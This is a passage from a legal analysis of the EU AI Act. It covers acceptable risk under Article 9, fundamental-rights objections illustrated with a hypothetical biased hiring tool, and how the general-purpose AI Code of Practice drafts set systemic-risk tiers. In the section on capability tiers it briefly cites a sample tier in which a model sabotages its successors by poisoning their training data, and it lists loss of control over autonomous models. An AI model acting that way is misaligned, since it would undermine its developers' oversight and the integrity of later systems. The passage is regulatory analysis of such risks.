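Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the amendment from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given Brussels more time. The postponement does leave the requirements of Article 9 unchanged. But extra time is a reasonable remedy if the problem is missing guidance, though it helps less if the problem is the duties themselves.

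### If the dates arrive before the standard

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the Commission has cited a risk management standard. A provider with no cited standard to follow does not get the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption puts the burden on the authorities to disprove conformity. Without the presumption, the provider has to show from its own documents that it complies.

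| What the provider has followed | Effect for Article 9 |
|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard on risk management | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
| Common specification | The same presumption |
| Published standard that the Commission has not cited | No presumption, but good evidence of accepted practice |
| Draft such as prEN 18228 | No presumption, and weaker evidence because the text may change |
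| EN 18286 on quality management | No presumption that the remaining risk is acceptable |

EN 18286 still helps a provider organise the work. It is uncertain how much legal protection the standard gives, even for Article 17, because the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems in Article 40(1) covers Articles 8 to 15. However, the 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) is based on the assumption that a presumption can also cover providers' other obligations.

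The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Neither is likely to settle what risk is acceptable for a particular product. The presumption of conformity that medical device makers gain from ISO 14971 under device law may not cover risks to fundamental rights.

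Most providers of Annex III systems can still sign their declaration without a standard or an outside opinion. They can use the May 2026 draft as a checklist, but they should record which version they followed and why they chose their acceptance criteria. An authority that examines the file in 2029 may well have the final standard to compare it with, and the date on the file will help explain any differences.

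## Whether a risk to fundamental rights can be acceptable

Some lawyers object that the idea of acceptable risk in Article 9 makes sense for burns and broken bones but has no proper meaning for privacy, dignity or equal treatment. Even a complete set of standards would not answer this objection. If these lawyers are right, the provider of a hiring tool cannot satisfy Article 9(5) by setting a limit on unfair rejections, however strict.

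### The objection, step by step

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, contrast risk managers, who ask how likely an unwanted event is and how bad it would be, with lawyers, who traditionally ask whether somebody has respected a right or violated it. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whose article on EU data protection law is a leading text in the debate, point out that rights are not tangible objects. As Gasiola and colleagues summarise their position, rights are moral boundaries for public and private bodies. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of crossing a boundary to an acceptable degree.

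Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, apply this argument to high-risk systems. Inspectors can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, but rights are "political constructs", and whether a product interferes with one depends on the right and on the local context. They seriously doubt that general technical standards could ever measure such interference precisely.

An interference with a right needs a legal justification, and its rarity does not provide one. If police officers search a single home without legal grounds, the search is unlawful even if they carried out a million proper searches that year. Malgieri and Santos cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who stresses that the EU's Court of Justice looks for a violation of rights and does not require proof of harm.

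Under Article 9, a company judges a risk that other people bear. Smuha and Yeung question whether this is acceptable at all, since the people at risk may judge it very differently. They also doubt that companies know enough to judge such risks. They recall that when the EU's expert group on AI piloted a checklist for trustworthy AI, most respondents were mystified by the request to consider fundamental rights. They cite no published figures, but Yeung was a member of the group and Smuha coordinated it.

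These steps are separable, because someone can accept that interferences with rights can be measured and still deny that a company may decide how many to tolerate.

### The Charter's own test

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to limit most rights. Under Article 52(1), a limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others.

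Suppose a government wants welfare offices to check applicants' bank statements with AI software. A law must permit the checks, and such a law must itself define the scope of the interference, as the Court of Justice held in a 2020 judgment on data transfers to the United States. Detecting fraud is a legitimate purpose. The checks are necessary only if no less intrusive method would work about as well, such as checking only applicants whose forms contain contradictions. Finally, the gain in fraud detection must justify the intrusion.

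No gain can justify taking away the essence, or core, of a right. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act and Fundamental Right Protection* (2025) notes that a limitation must respect this essence as well as be proportionate. In 2015 the Court of Justice found that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life.

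These conditions do not include probability, but it can affect proportionality. Software that wrongly flags many honest applicants intrudes on more people for the same gain than software that wrongly flags few. Article 9(5) is also a poor legal basis for an interference, because it allows some risk to remain without defining which interferences are permissible or how far they may go.

Lawyers call rights that the state may limit in this way qualified rights. They include private life, data protection and the freedom to conduct a business. Freedom from torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is an absolute right, which no law or emergency can limit.

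Few AI providers make products that could affect an absolute right, but those that make software for asylum authorities do. A wrong assessment could contribute to sending someone back to a country where they face torture. Article 19(2) of the Charter prohibits removal where there is a "serious risk" of this, even if the torture never happens. Rights law therefore also uses risk as a test, but it does so to prohibit an act, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act allows a product onto the market if the risk is small enough.

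### Interference comes in degrees

Malgieri and Santos accept that a right is either violated or not, but argue that interferences with it vary in severity. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most serious interferences with privacy. At some point on this scale, a court will find a violation.

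The Court of Justice reasons in a similar way. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on the storage of communications data, it required "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public interest is proportionate to it. The legislators also seem to have treated harm to fundamental rights as a matter of degree, since Recital 48 of the AI Act refers to assessing "the severity of the harm" in connection with Charter rights.

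Malgieri and Santos would assess severity before likelihood, because a company has to know what the interference is before it can estimate how often it will happen. They warn that counting only financial and medical harm, which is easiest to quantify, leaves out much of what privacy and free expression protect.

Their argument is a good answer to the claim that interferences cannot be measured, but it gives less support to the view that a company may accept them. In the case law, a more serious interference needs a weightier reason, and a court checks the reason. The *Google Spain* judgment of 2014 is closest to the situation of an AI provider because it concerned a company. The Court held that the search engine operator's economic interest alone could not justify such a potentially serious interference. By analogy, a provider could hardly justify leaving a serious interference in its product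 by arguing that removing it would reduce profits.

Yeung and Bygrave themselves offer a way to reconcile risk with rights. As Malgieri and Santos explain it, the risk lies in legal uncertainty, because nobody may know yet whether a practice involving a new technology violates a right. The closer the practice comes to a clear violation, the more precautions the company should take. Malgieri and Santos object that this gives companies no concrete criteria, and that even seemingly clear cases can be complicated in practice.

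Other researchers have tried to supply criteria. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a tool that combines a questionnaire about a system's context with a matrix that scores its impact on particular rights. The score can help a provider decide which problem to address first, but it cannot establish that the remaining interference is lawful. *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a guide to a practical assessment tool, stresses that nobody can hard-code compliance with fundamental rights into software and that each use needs its own examination.

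### Probability and severity: which comes first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that calculating risk is compatible with protecting rights, provided that severity takes priority over probability. They examine several ways to combine the two.

The simplest measure of risk is expected risk, the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all harmful events E, where P(E) is the probability of E and s(E) is its severity. This formula can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a common nuisance, and it needs a unit of severity. Money works for property, and courts sometimes award money for violations of other rights, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But money is a strange measure of free expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights from less to more serious instead.

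A balancing analysis also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and the cost of regulation. Gasiola and colleagues find this approach in the AI Act, which bans emotion recognition at work because it interferes with workers' rights but permits it for medical or safety reasons.

In a severity-first approach, the assessor first asks how grave a harm would be and considers its probability only if the harm is grave enough. Starting with probability can change which systems count as high-risk, because it excludes grave but rare harms at the outset. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the legislators put severity first. The legislators restricted the police's use of live facial recognition in public places without calculating how often it would cause harm. They also chose the uses in Annex III for the gravity of their possible effects, and Article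 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk from high-risk classification.

Gasiola and colleagues hold that when an interference affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. But they add that if the probability is very low, strict requirements may still be justified instead of a ban. Those who treat a right as a boundary disagree, because they don't consider a small chance of crossing it a reason for leniency.

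Gasiola and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from how the legislators sorted systems into classes. Legislators may limit rights by law if they respect the Charter, but companies have no such power, so the argument does not transfer easily to a provider's judgement under Article 9. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that if providers choose the method themselves, they can engage in "risk hacking", which the paper had already illustrated with companies that collect little data. Article 9 gives providers another opportunity for this because it leaves open the choice between expected risk, balancing and severity-first.

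### How the draft standard treats rights

The draft risk management standard counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if it causes no detriment. The version reproduced by iTeh Standards defines an interference as an "impairment of the protection provided", so covert surveillance can be harmful even if nobody notices it. People's perceptions may help to show an interference but are not conclusive. The draft also states that severity need not be a number, so a provider may rank interferences in words.

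The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit or infringe, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. Its third category is privately enforceable rights, such as protection against discrimination, for which legislation or court rulings give companies an enhanced legal responsibility. Other rights bind only the state, but a provider still cannot ignore them, because the definition of harm covers all fundamental rights and a public authority may use its product.

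These definitions answer part of the objection. If a welfare office lawfully checks an applicant's bank statements, it interferes with a qualified right, and the draft counts the interference as harm. A provider that accepts this harm accepts only what the law already permits. The objection still applies to interferences that have no legal justification.

For an absolute right, the only criterion consistent with the definition is that no violation may occur. No test can prove that none will occur, so a provider of asylum software would have to rely on design, for example by limiting the software to translating documents and finding information about countries. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because a mistranslated document can also lead to a wrong decision. Human officers make mistakes too, and states may still decide asylum claims under the prohibition, but they may never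 accept a known risk of torture to decide them faster.

Annex C of the draft covers how protection varies between fundamental rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, meaning it contains guidance but no requirements. A provider could depart from it and still claim to follow the standard, but would then have to explain to an authority why its own method was better.

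Defining acceptable risk by the current values of society is awkward for fundamental rights. These rights exist partly to protect minorities from the majority, so surveys of public opinion are not a safe basis for judging risks to them. If most people in a country did not mind a hiring tool that disadvantaged an ethnic minority, that would not make the disadvantage acceptable.

### A hiring tool that shortlists 100 people too few

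A hypothetical CV-screening tool handles 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority. It shortlists 20 per cent of the other applicants but only 15 per cent of the minority applicants, although both groups are equally qualified. As a result, it shortlists 300 minority applicants instead of 400. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of this size. Nobody can tell which 100 of the 1,700 rejected minority applicants would have been shortlisted if the rates had been equal.

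The provider rates severity from 1 to 10, gives a lost place on a shortlist a 4 and accepts any risk that scores up to 0.25. Each minority applicant has a 5 per cent chance of losing a place, so the score is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, and the provider accepts the risk. It could lower the score further by averaging over all 10,000 applicants, which reduces the probability to 1 per cent and the score to 0.04. If one shortlisted person in ten gets the job, it could instead count only the ten lost jobs and rate each as a 9. Each minority applicant then has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing a job, and the score is 0.045.

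The order in which a provider considers probability and severity also matters. A provider that first discards every risk with a probability below 10 per cent would never examine the gap. One that starts with severity would probably consider a disadvantage linked to ethnic origin serious enough to investigate, and would then find that 5 per cent is far from negligible.

Suppose the gap arises because the tool favours applicants who live near the workplace, and few members of the minority do. Removing the postcode from the ranking would cost €30,000 and reduce the shortfall from 100 people a year to 20. That is €375 in the first year for each person who regains a place. A balancing analysis requires the provider to decide whether a fair chance at a job is worth €375 and to consider the tool's benefits, which go mainly to employers.

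Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The disadvantage does not have to be serious, as the Court of Justice held in 2015 in *CHEZ*, a case about electricity meters that a Bulgarian company had mounted several metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district. Ranking by postcode is hard to justify if the employer could ask applicants whether they can get to work on time.

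If the employer is a ministry, the Charter test also applies to its recruitment, since EU equality law covers it. The tool probably respects the essence of the right to equal treatment, because it leaves members of the minority a real chance of being shortlisted. But the ministry would need a law that allows it to select staff this way, and would have to show that no milder method was available. It would very likely fail on both points.

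The answers change with the cause of the gap, as the following variations show. The severity rating stays at 4.

| Cause of the gap | Minority applicants shortlisted | Score (limit 0.25) | Discrimination law | Charter test for a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by postcode | 15% | 0.2, acceptable | Unlawful | Fails on legal basis and necessity |
| Language test that the job requires | 15% | 0.2, acceptable | Lawful | Passes if a law provides for the test |
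| Language test that the job requires | 10% | 0.4, not acceptable | Lawful if no easier test would do | May pass, but needs stronger reasons |
| Ethnic origin used as a factor | 19.9% | 0.004, acceptable | Unlawful | Fails |

The score depends on the size of the gap, while both legal tests depend mainly on the reason for the gap and on whether the employer had an alternative. In the last row, only two people a year lose their place because of the tool, but using ethnic origin is direct discrimination. An employer can justify that only in rare cases, such as when origin is a genuine requirement of the job. Even with the severity raised to 10, the score would be only 0.01.

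A provider could avoid this result by treating every unlawful disadvantage as unacceptable, whatever its probability. This rule is sensible, but the provider would then be deciding acceptability by legal analysis and using the score only to help rank the risks that pass.

Numbers still matter in court because a claimant needs evidence. If the provider removes the postcode, the tool shortlists 380 members of the minority instead of 400. A fair tool would shortlist 380 or fewer about one year in seven, so one year's figures would prove little.

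### Passing Article 9 and breaking equality law

A provider could thus follow its own criteria, document a score of 0.2 and sell a tool that leads employers to discriminate. Its declaration of conformity would not protect the employers. Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law.

However, this provider may not have complied with Article 9. It knew that the intended use of its tool would produce an unlawful result, and removing the postcode was a feasible design measure under Article 9(5)(a). The Act aims to protect Charter rights, and according to the draft standard, the Charter guides the interpretation of all EU legislation. An authority would therefore have good grounds to reject the judgement that the risk was acceptable.

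By contrast, a provider that tested the tool properly, found no gap and had no reason to expect one may have complied with Article 9 even if a gap appears later. An employer can still be liable, because indirect discrimination does not require intent. The provider accepted the chance of an undetected violation, which no software seller can avoid, but it did not accept a violation. This is the most defensible meaning of acceptable risk for fundamental rights, and it is close to the uncertainty that Yeung and Bygrave describe.

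The provider also cannot foresee every job its software will be used to fill. The same language test may be lawful for hiring interpreters but unlawful for hiring warehouse staff. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a study based on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) calls for practical guidance and warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

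One response is that Article 9 was not meant to settle questions of rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". On this reading, the provider decides only whether its product is fit for sale, and courts decide whether someone has violated a right. This reading fits the Act's structure but leaves applicants dependent on remedies that come after the harm. Smuha and Yeung, who doubt that the Act will protect rights effectively, expect the Charter, data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights to become even more important as AI spreads.

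Member states have limited room to close the gap. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so a state could not add a stricter rights test to Article 9. But the impact assessment for public-sector deployers is only a minimum, so authorities may examine a system's effects on rights more rigorously before a public body uses it.

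For private employers, much depends on who has the evidence of bias. If a small firm receives 40 applications from the minority and its tool shortlists 6 people, when a fair tool would shortlist 8 on average, the firm cannot tell whether the tool is biased. A fair tool would shortlist 6 or fewer more than a quarter of the time. The provider can see the pattern across all its customers, but a rejected applicant usually sees none of this evidence. In 2012 the Court of Justice held in *Meister* that EU equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything may count as a sign of discrimination.

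## Legal basis and drafting of the systemic risk criteria

Article 9 makes acceptable risk a legal condition, although the concept fits awkwardly with fundamental rights. For models with systemic risk, however, the word "acceptable" comes only from the Code of Practice, so a provider can question whether the Act requires it to find its risks acceptable at all.

### What the Act requires of model providers

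Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It sets no level of acceptable risk and does not make release depend on the result.

Article 56(2)(d) says the Code should contain measures for assessing and managing systemic risks in proportion to their severity and probability. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, recitals 111 to 113 cover model classification, and recitals 114 and 115 explain providers' duties. None of these provisions mentions acceptable or residual risk.

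Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to write acceptance criteria and to stop if a model's risks do not meet them. The Code cites only Article 55(1) as the legal basis, so the commitment depends entirely on the words "assess and mitigate" in that article. The third draft also cited Article 56(2)(d), but that provision sets out what the AI Office should ensure a code covers and imposes no duty on providers.

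Article 55 may provide a basis for acceptance criteria, because a provider reducing a risk has to stop at some point. In the earlier example of disguised requests to a language model for help with attacks on hospitals, the ordinary filter let through 200 requests a year and the newer detector let through 20. If any reduction counted as mitigation, a filter that stopped a single request would satisfy Article 55. The legislators can hardly have meant that, so the article must imply some standard of sufficiency, which acceptance criteria make explicit. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, a power that would make little sense if every risk became tolerable once the provider had done something about it.

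The opposing argument is that the drafters of the Code added a duty that the legislators did not write. Article 9(5) shows that the legislators knew how to make a sale depend on acceptable risk, but they did not do so in Article 55. The Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would have required providers of "foundation models", the term it then used, to document the risks they could not mitigate, and the negotiators dropped even that requirement. A duty to take sufficient measures also differs from a ban on release. A provider that installs the detector has mitigated the risk as well as anyone can, but under the Code it must still hold the model back if the remaining 20 answers are too many.

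Article 55 probably forbids a provider to leave an excessive risk in place. The contrast with Article 9 is weaker evidence against this reading than it may seem, because the negotiators added the rules on systemic risk in the last months of 2023, kept them short and left the detail to a code. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose also includes a high level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with letting a provider knowingly release a disastrous model.

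Article 55 less clearly requires companies to write down criteria in advance and divide them into tiers. This part of Commitment 4 is better understood as one method of showing compliance, and a company that dislikes the method can decline to sign the Code. The dispute would become serious if the Commission treated a non-signatory's lack of written criteria as a breach in itself.

### What following the Code proves

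Under Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, assess whether a code adequately covers the providers' obligations. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in August 2025, and the European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply.

The Code's first objective is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, but it also states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. This is consistent with the adequacy assessment, which concerned the text of the Code, not the criteria that each company would later write under it. If the language model's provider set its limit at 200 dangerous answers a year and justified it poorly, it would have followed the Code's steps, but the Commission could still conclude that it had not mitigated the risk enough.

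Signing thus gives a company a recognised method and a vocabulary it shares with its supervisor, but no immunity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### Four versions in eight months

Independent experts wrote the Code, with organisational support and legal advice from the AI Office. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups on systemic risk. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft drew 354 and the survey on the second drew 336. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and about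 four weeks, over Christmas, to comment on the second.

The other two drafts are the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The versions differ most in how they define the limit and how much they let the provider decide.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
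|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | An "intolerable" tier | An "unacceptable" tier | An "unacceptable" tier | At least one tier the model has not reached |
| Where tiers are compulsory | For the sources of risk the provider identifies | For every identified risk | For four selected risks | For the four, and for other identified risks if suitable |
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Provider's choice, such as capabilities or expected harm | Provider's choice, if measurable | Capabilities, with other measures as a supplement |
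| Scale shared by all providers | Open question | Where possible | No | No |
| Release despite reaching the limit | With better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis | With safeguards that make the risk acceptable | With safeguards that make the risk acceptable | With safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
| Further reduction of acceptable risk | Expected | As appropriate | Provider must consider it | No separate step |

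The first draft left the central problem open. It would have required signatories to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", but the chairs asked readers what those tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. They also wondered whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity.

Under that draft, a provider could also have overridden its own limit. If its conditions for stopping applied, it could continue by improving its safeguards or by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The second draft removed the cost-benefit option and only encouraged providers to consider benefits when they explained a release. Companies could then no longer argue that a product's benefits justified an unacceptable risk. But a model that helps both vaccine researchers and makers of biological weapons has real benefits,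 and the procedure no longer had a step where these could change the decision. In their note on the change, the chairs do not explain why they removed the option. They mention only that they had added detail on decisions and clarified that outsiders need not take part in them.

### The common scale

Measure 4.2 of the second draft required signatories to define an unacceptable tier for each identified risk. They were to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and to follow any available AI Office guidance, including on which level was unacceptable. This draft came closest of the four versions to setting a public standard of acceptable systemic risk.

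Measure II.1.2 of the third draft introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and removed the scale. Signatories still had to align their criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance where it existed. The chairs explained that a fixed scale "contradicted the flexibility" that the same measure gave signatories in defining tiers. This is correct as a point of drafting, because tiers defined by expected deaths and tiers defined by test scores do not fit on one scale. But the chairs could also have resolved the contradiction by limiting the flexibility.

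Without the scale, two companies could treat the same ability differently while each followed its own rules and used measurable tiers. One might set its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks at a model that can break into a small firm's network without human help, and the other at a model that can match a state's hackers. If each then trained a model that could break into the small firm's network but not match the state's hackers, the company with the lower threshold would have to add safeguards or stop, while the other could treat the ability as within its limit.

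There were also good reasons against a scale. Tests of dangerous capabilities were changing quickly, and a scale fixed in 2025 might have measured the wrong thing a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks with their own thresholds, and a common scale would have forced at least some of them to redo that work. A shared scale for one well-studied risk, with a date for revision, would have partly answered these objections, but none of the drafts contained one.

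The final Measure 4.1 also drops the specific reference to international best practice and AI Office guidance. A general recital still requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance. The Office could therefore publish its view of what level of risk is unacceptable, though a signatory could respond that the measure lets providers choose their own tiers.

### Tiers based on capabilities

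The third draft contained two sample tiers, which the chairs offered only to illustrate the structure. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. According to the sample, the security measures needed to reach that tier safely did not yet exist. In the other, a model sabotaged the development of its successors by poisoning their training data. Tiers could be defined by an ability, as in the first sample, or by a behaviour, as in the second.

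In the final version, every tier must be based on model capabilities. Providers can test these before release, when they cannot yet observe the harm a model will do. The chairs made a similar point in the third draft, where they narrowed the duty to forecast because respondents had told them that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an AI Frontiers article in favour of the Code, counts it as progress that companies must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

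However, capability is only part of the risk. A moderately persuasive model with 300 million users may distort an election more than a very persuasive one with 10,000. The second draft allowed tiers based on the expected scale and type of use. Under the final text, a provider may add measures of scale or type of use but may not base a tier on them alone.

The duty to define an "unacceptable" tier also disappeared. A signatory now needs at least one tier that its model has not reached. A company with four tiers and a model at the third meets this requirement, and when its next model reaches the fourth, it can add a fifth. A separate duty prevents the company from moving the limit indefinitely, because it must justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The protection now depends on the quality of that justification and on whether the AI Office challenges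 it.

The final Code is stricter than the third draft in two respects. Signatories must define tiers for every identified risk for which tiers are suitable, not just for four risks. They must also judge both the overall systemic risk and each risk separately, as providers of high-risk systems do under Article 9(5) of the AI Act.

Less visibly, the drafting also weakened the duty to reduce risks already below the limit. The first draft required providers to describe how they would minimise risk beyond keeping it tolerable. The third required a provider that found a risk acceptable to consider whether the remaining risk warranted more mitigation. The final commitment on safety measures requires only enough mitigation to make the risk acceptable. If the language model's provider accepts 200 dangerous answers and can justify that figure, Commitment 4 does not require it to consider the detector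 that would leave 20. It would still have to consider the detector, because under the Code's recitals appropriate measures often have to be state of the art.

### Who asked for the changes

The chairs published short explanations with the second and third drafts. These refer to "stakeholders" or "respondents" without naming them, so readers can seldom trace a change to a particular company or group.

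The chairs attribute some changes to feedback. Stakeholders thought tiers might not suit every risk, so the third draft made them compulsory only for selected risks. Respondents to the first draft had objected to a rule that the safety report for the AI Office must be the same as the one used internally. They warned that legal departments might then insist on strict approval before staff could research a systemic risk. The chairs accepted this and asked only for the reasoning behind the decision. The AI Office lost a way to check that it saw what managers had seen, but the warning was plausible, since a company may produce fewer documents if it fears the consequences of having them.

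The chairs said they dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators because the indicators were vulnerable to gaming. One indicator was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. A company could have met this target by setting the tiers so high that no model would ever reach them.

In February 2025, Google also publicly criticised the second draft, and Meta announced that it would not sign the Code in that form, calling its requirements unworkable. Meta did not sign the final version either. Much of the dispute concerned copyright and testing by outsiders. It is not evidence that either company asked for the removal of the common scale, though both benefited from that removal.

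Others thought the third draft left too much open. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* found its individual requests fairly sensible but counted the word "appropriate" 107 times in the safety section and asked who would decide what it meant. The final Measure 4.1 still refers to "appropriate systemic risk tiers". By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, praised the measure on acceptance criteria in its comments, *EU AI Act*, for making release decisions more transparent. The criteria do achieve this, because an outsider who reads them learns how a company reached its decision, which is useful even to someone who would have set the limit elsewhere.

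### How six risks became four

The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks that every signatory had to address: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated research as part of loss of human oversight, which left five. The third removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The final Code keeps the remaining four as its "specified systemic risks", for which a signatory must always define tiers.

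Under the second draft, a risk belonged on the list if international frameworks recognised it, model providers could assess it, and existing work showed that such assessment was possible. These tests favour risks that AI companies and researchers already study, which is sensible for a code that must work immediately but puts neglected risks at a disadvantage. The tests do not explain why discrimination was later dropped from the list, because the second draft applied them and still included it.

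The Act's definition of systemic risk offers a better explanation. Article 3(65) covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Only a very capable model can plan a sophisticated cyberattack, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The third draft required every risk a provider might add to the compulsory four to be specific to high-impact capabilities. However, recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention, and Article 3(65) includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

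The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained that the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights out of the mandatory list. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the third draft had weakened the safeguards and narrowed the range of risks. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying each vehicle model built with them.

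The comparison is a reply to a common defence of the change, that Article 9 already covers discrimination by hiring tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 hiring tools like the one in the earlier example run on the same language model, and that a slight bias in the model makes each of them shortlist 380 minority applicants a year instead of 400. A gap that small could be chance in any single tool, but across all the tools 10,000 people a year lose a place on a shortlist. The model's provider is best placed to find the cause.

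The model's provider may be unable to correct the bias alone, because it can also depend on how each firm words its instructions to the model. That is a reason to share the duty, and the second draft allowed for risks that a model provider can assess but not mitigate.

The final Code restores part of what the third draft removed. A signatory must list possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and analyse whether any of them stems from its model. If it finds that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it must set acceptance criteria for that risk, though these need not be tiers. If it concludes that discrimination is not such a risk, it needs no criteria for it, but it must describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified the risks.

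## How systemic risk acceptance criteria work in practice

Signatories write their own acceptance criteria, but the Code prescribes the steps for writing and using them. The company in the earlier example, whose language model receives disguised requests for help with cyberattacks on hospitals, must follow these steps before it releases a model. All figures for the company are again invented.

### Estimating the risk

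The company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks that every signatory must consider, so the company writes scenarios for them. In one scenario, a criminal gang with little expertise uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom for the patient records. The company tests how well the model can hack and collects other evidence, such as past incidents and the abilities of rival models. It also works out how the model's answers could lead to an attack.

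Under Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number, a score such as "moderate", or an entry in a table that combines probability and impact, such as "unlikely" and "high".

Verbal likelihood categories can group very different risks together. Suppose the company calls any event with a yearly chance below 10 per cent "unlikely". A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing €1 billion of damage then gets the same entry as a model with a 9 per cent chance, although the expected damage is €1 million a year for the first and €90 million for the second.

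The Code allows ranges as well as exact figures, so companies can still give a numerical estimate if they think that nobody has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to justify an exact figure, or that false precision could mislead a supervisor. A supervisor learns more from "between 0.1 and 9 per cent" than from "unlikely", because the width of the range shows how little the company knows.

### Setting the tiers

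Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, one tier might be the ability to solve 50 per cent of a collection of difficult hacking tasks.

The risk can still be acceptable when a model reaches a tier. In its framework, the document that contains its criteria, the company must describe in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier. For example, the ordinary text filter might be enough below 50 per cent, but above that the company might need the newer detector and identity checks on customers who want to use the hacking functions. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier already reached, so that it can prepare these safeguards in time.

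The company must then justify why using the tiers this way makes each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The 50 per cent figure means little without this explanation. The company might argue that a model scoring 49 per cent still fails tasks an attacker needs to get from one infected computer to the hospital's records. If the model fails only tasks an attacker can skip, the company has set the tier too high.

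METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template that companies can adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's sample tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect it against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company would also need filters, identity checks and monitoring for misuse.

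A model reaches the template's tier for biological and chemical weapons if its help to non-experts could lead to more than 100 deaths. Nobody can safely test that outcome, so the template uses three models from 2025 as a reference, chosen because their developers had taken precautions in case the models were already that dangerous. A new model with similar test results would count as reaching the tier. This is practical, but it makes one company's limit depend on how cautious other companies were. The template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank.

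METR warned in the November 2025 version that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company that copies it therefore gets a structure but still has to supply the justification that Measure 4.1 requires.

### The safety margin

The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. It does not specify how large the margin must be.

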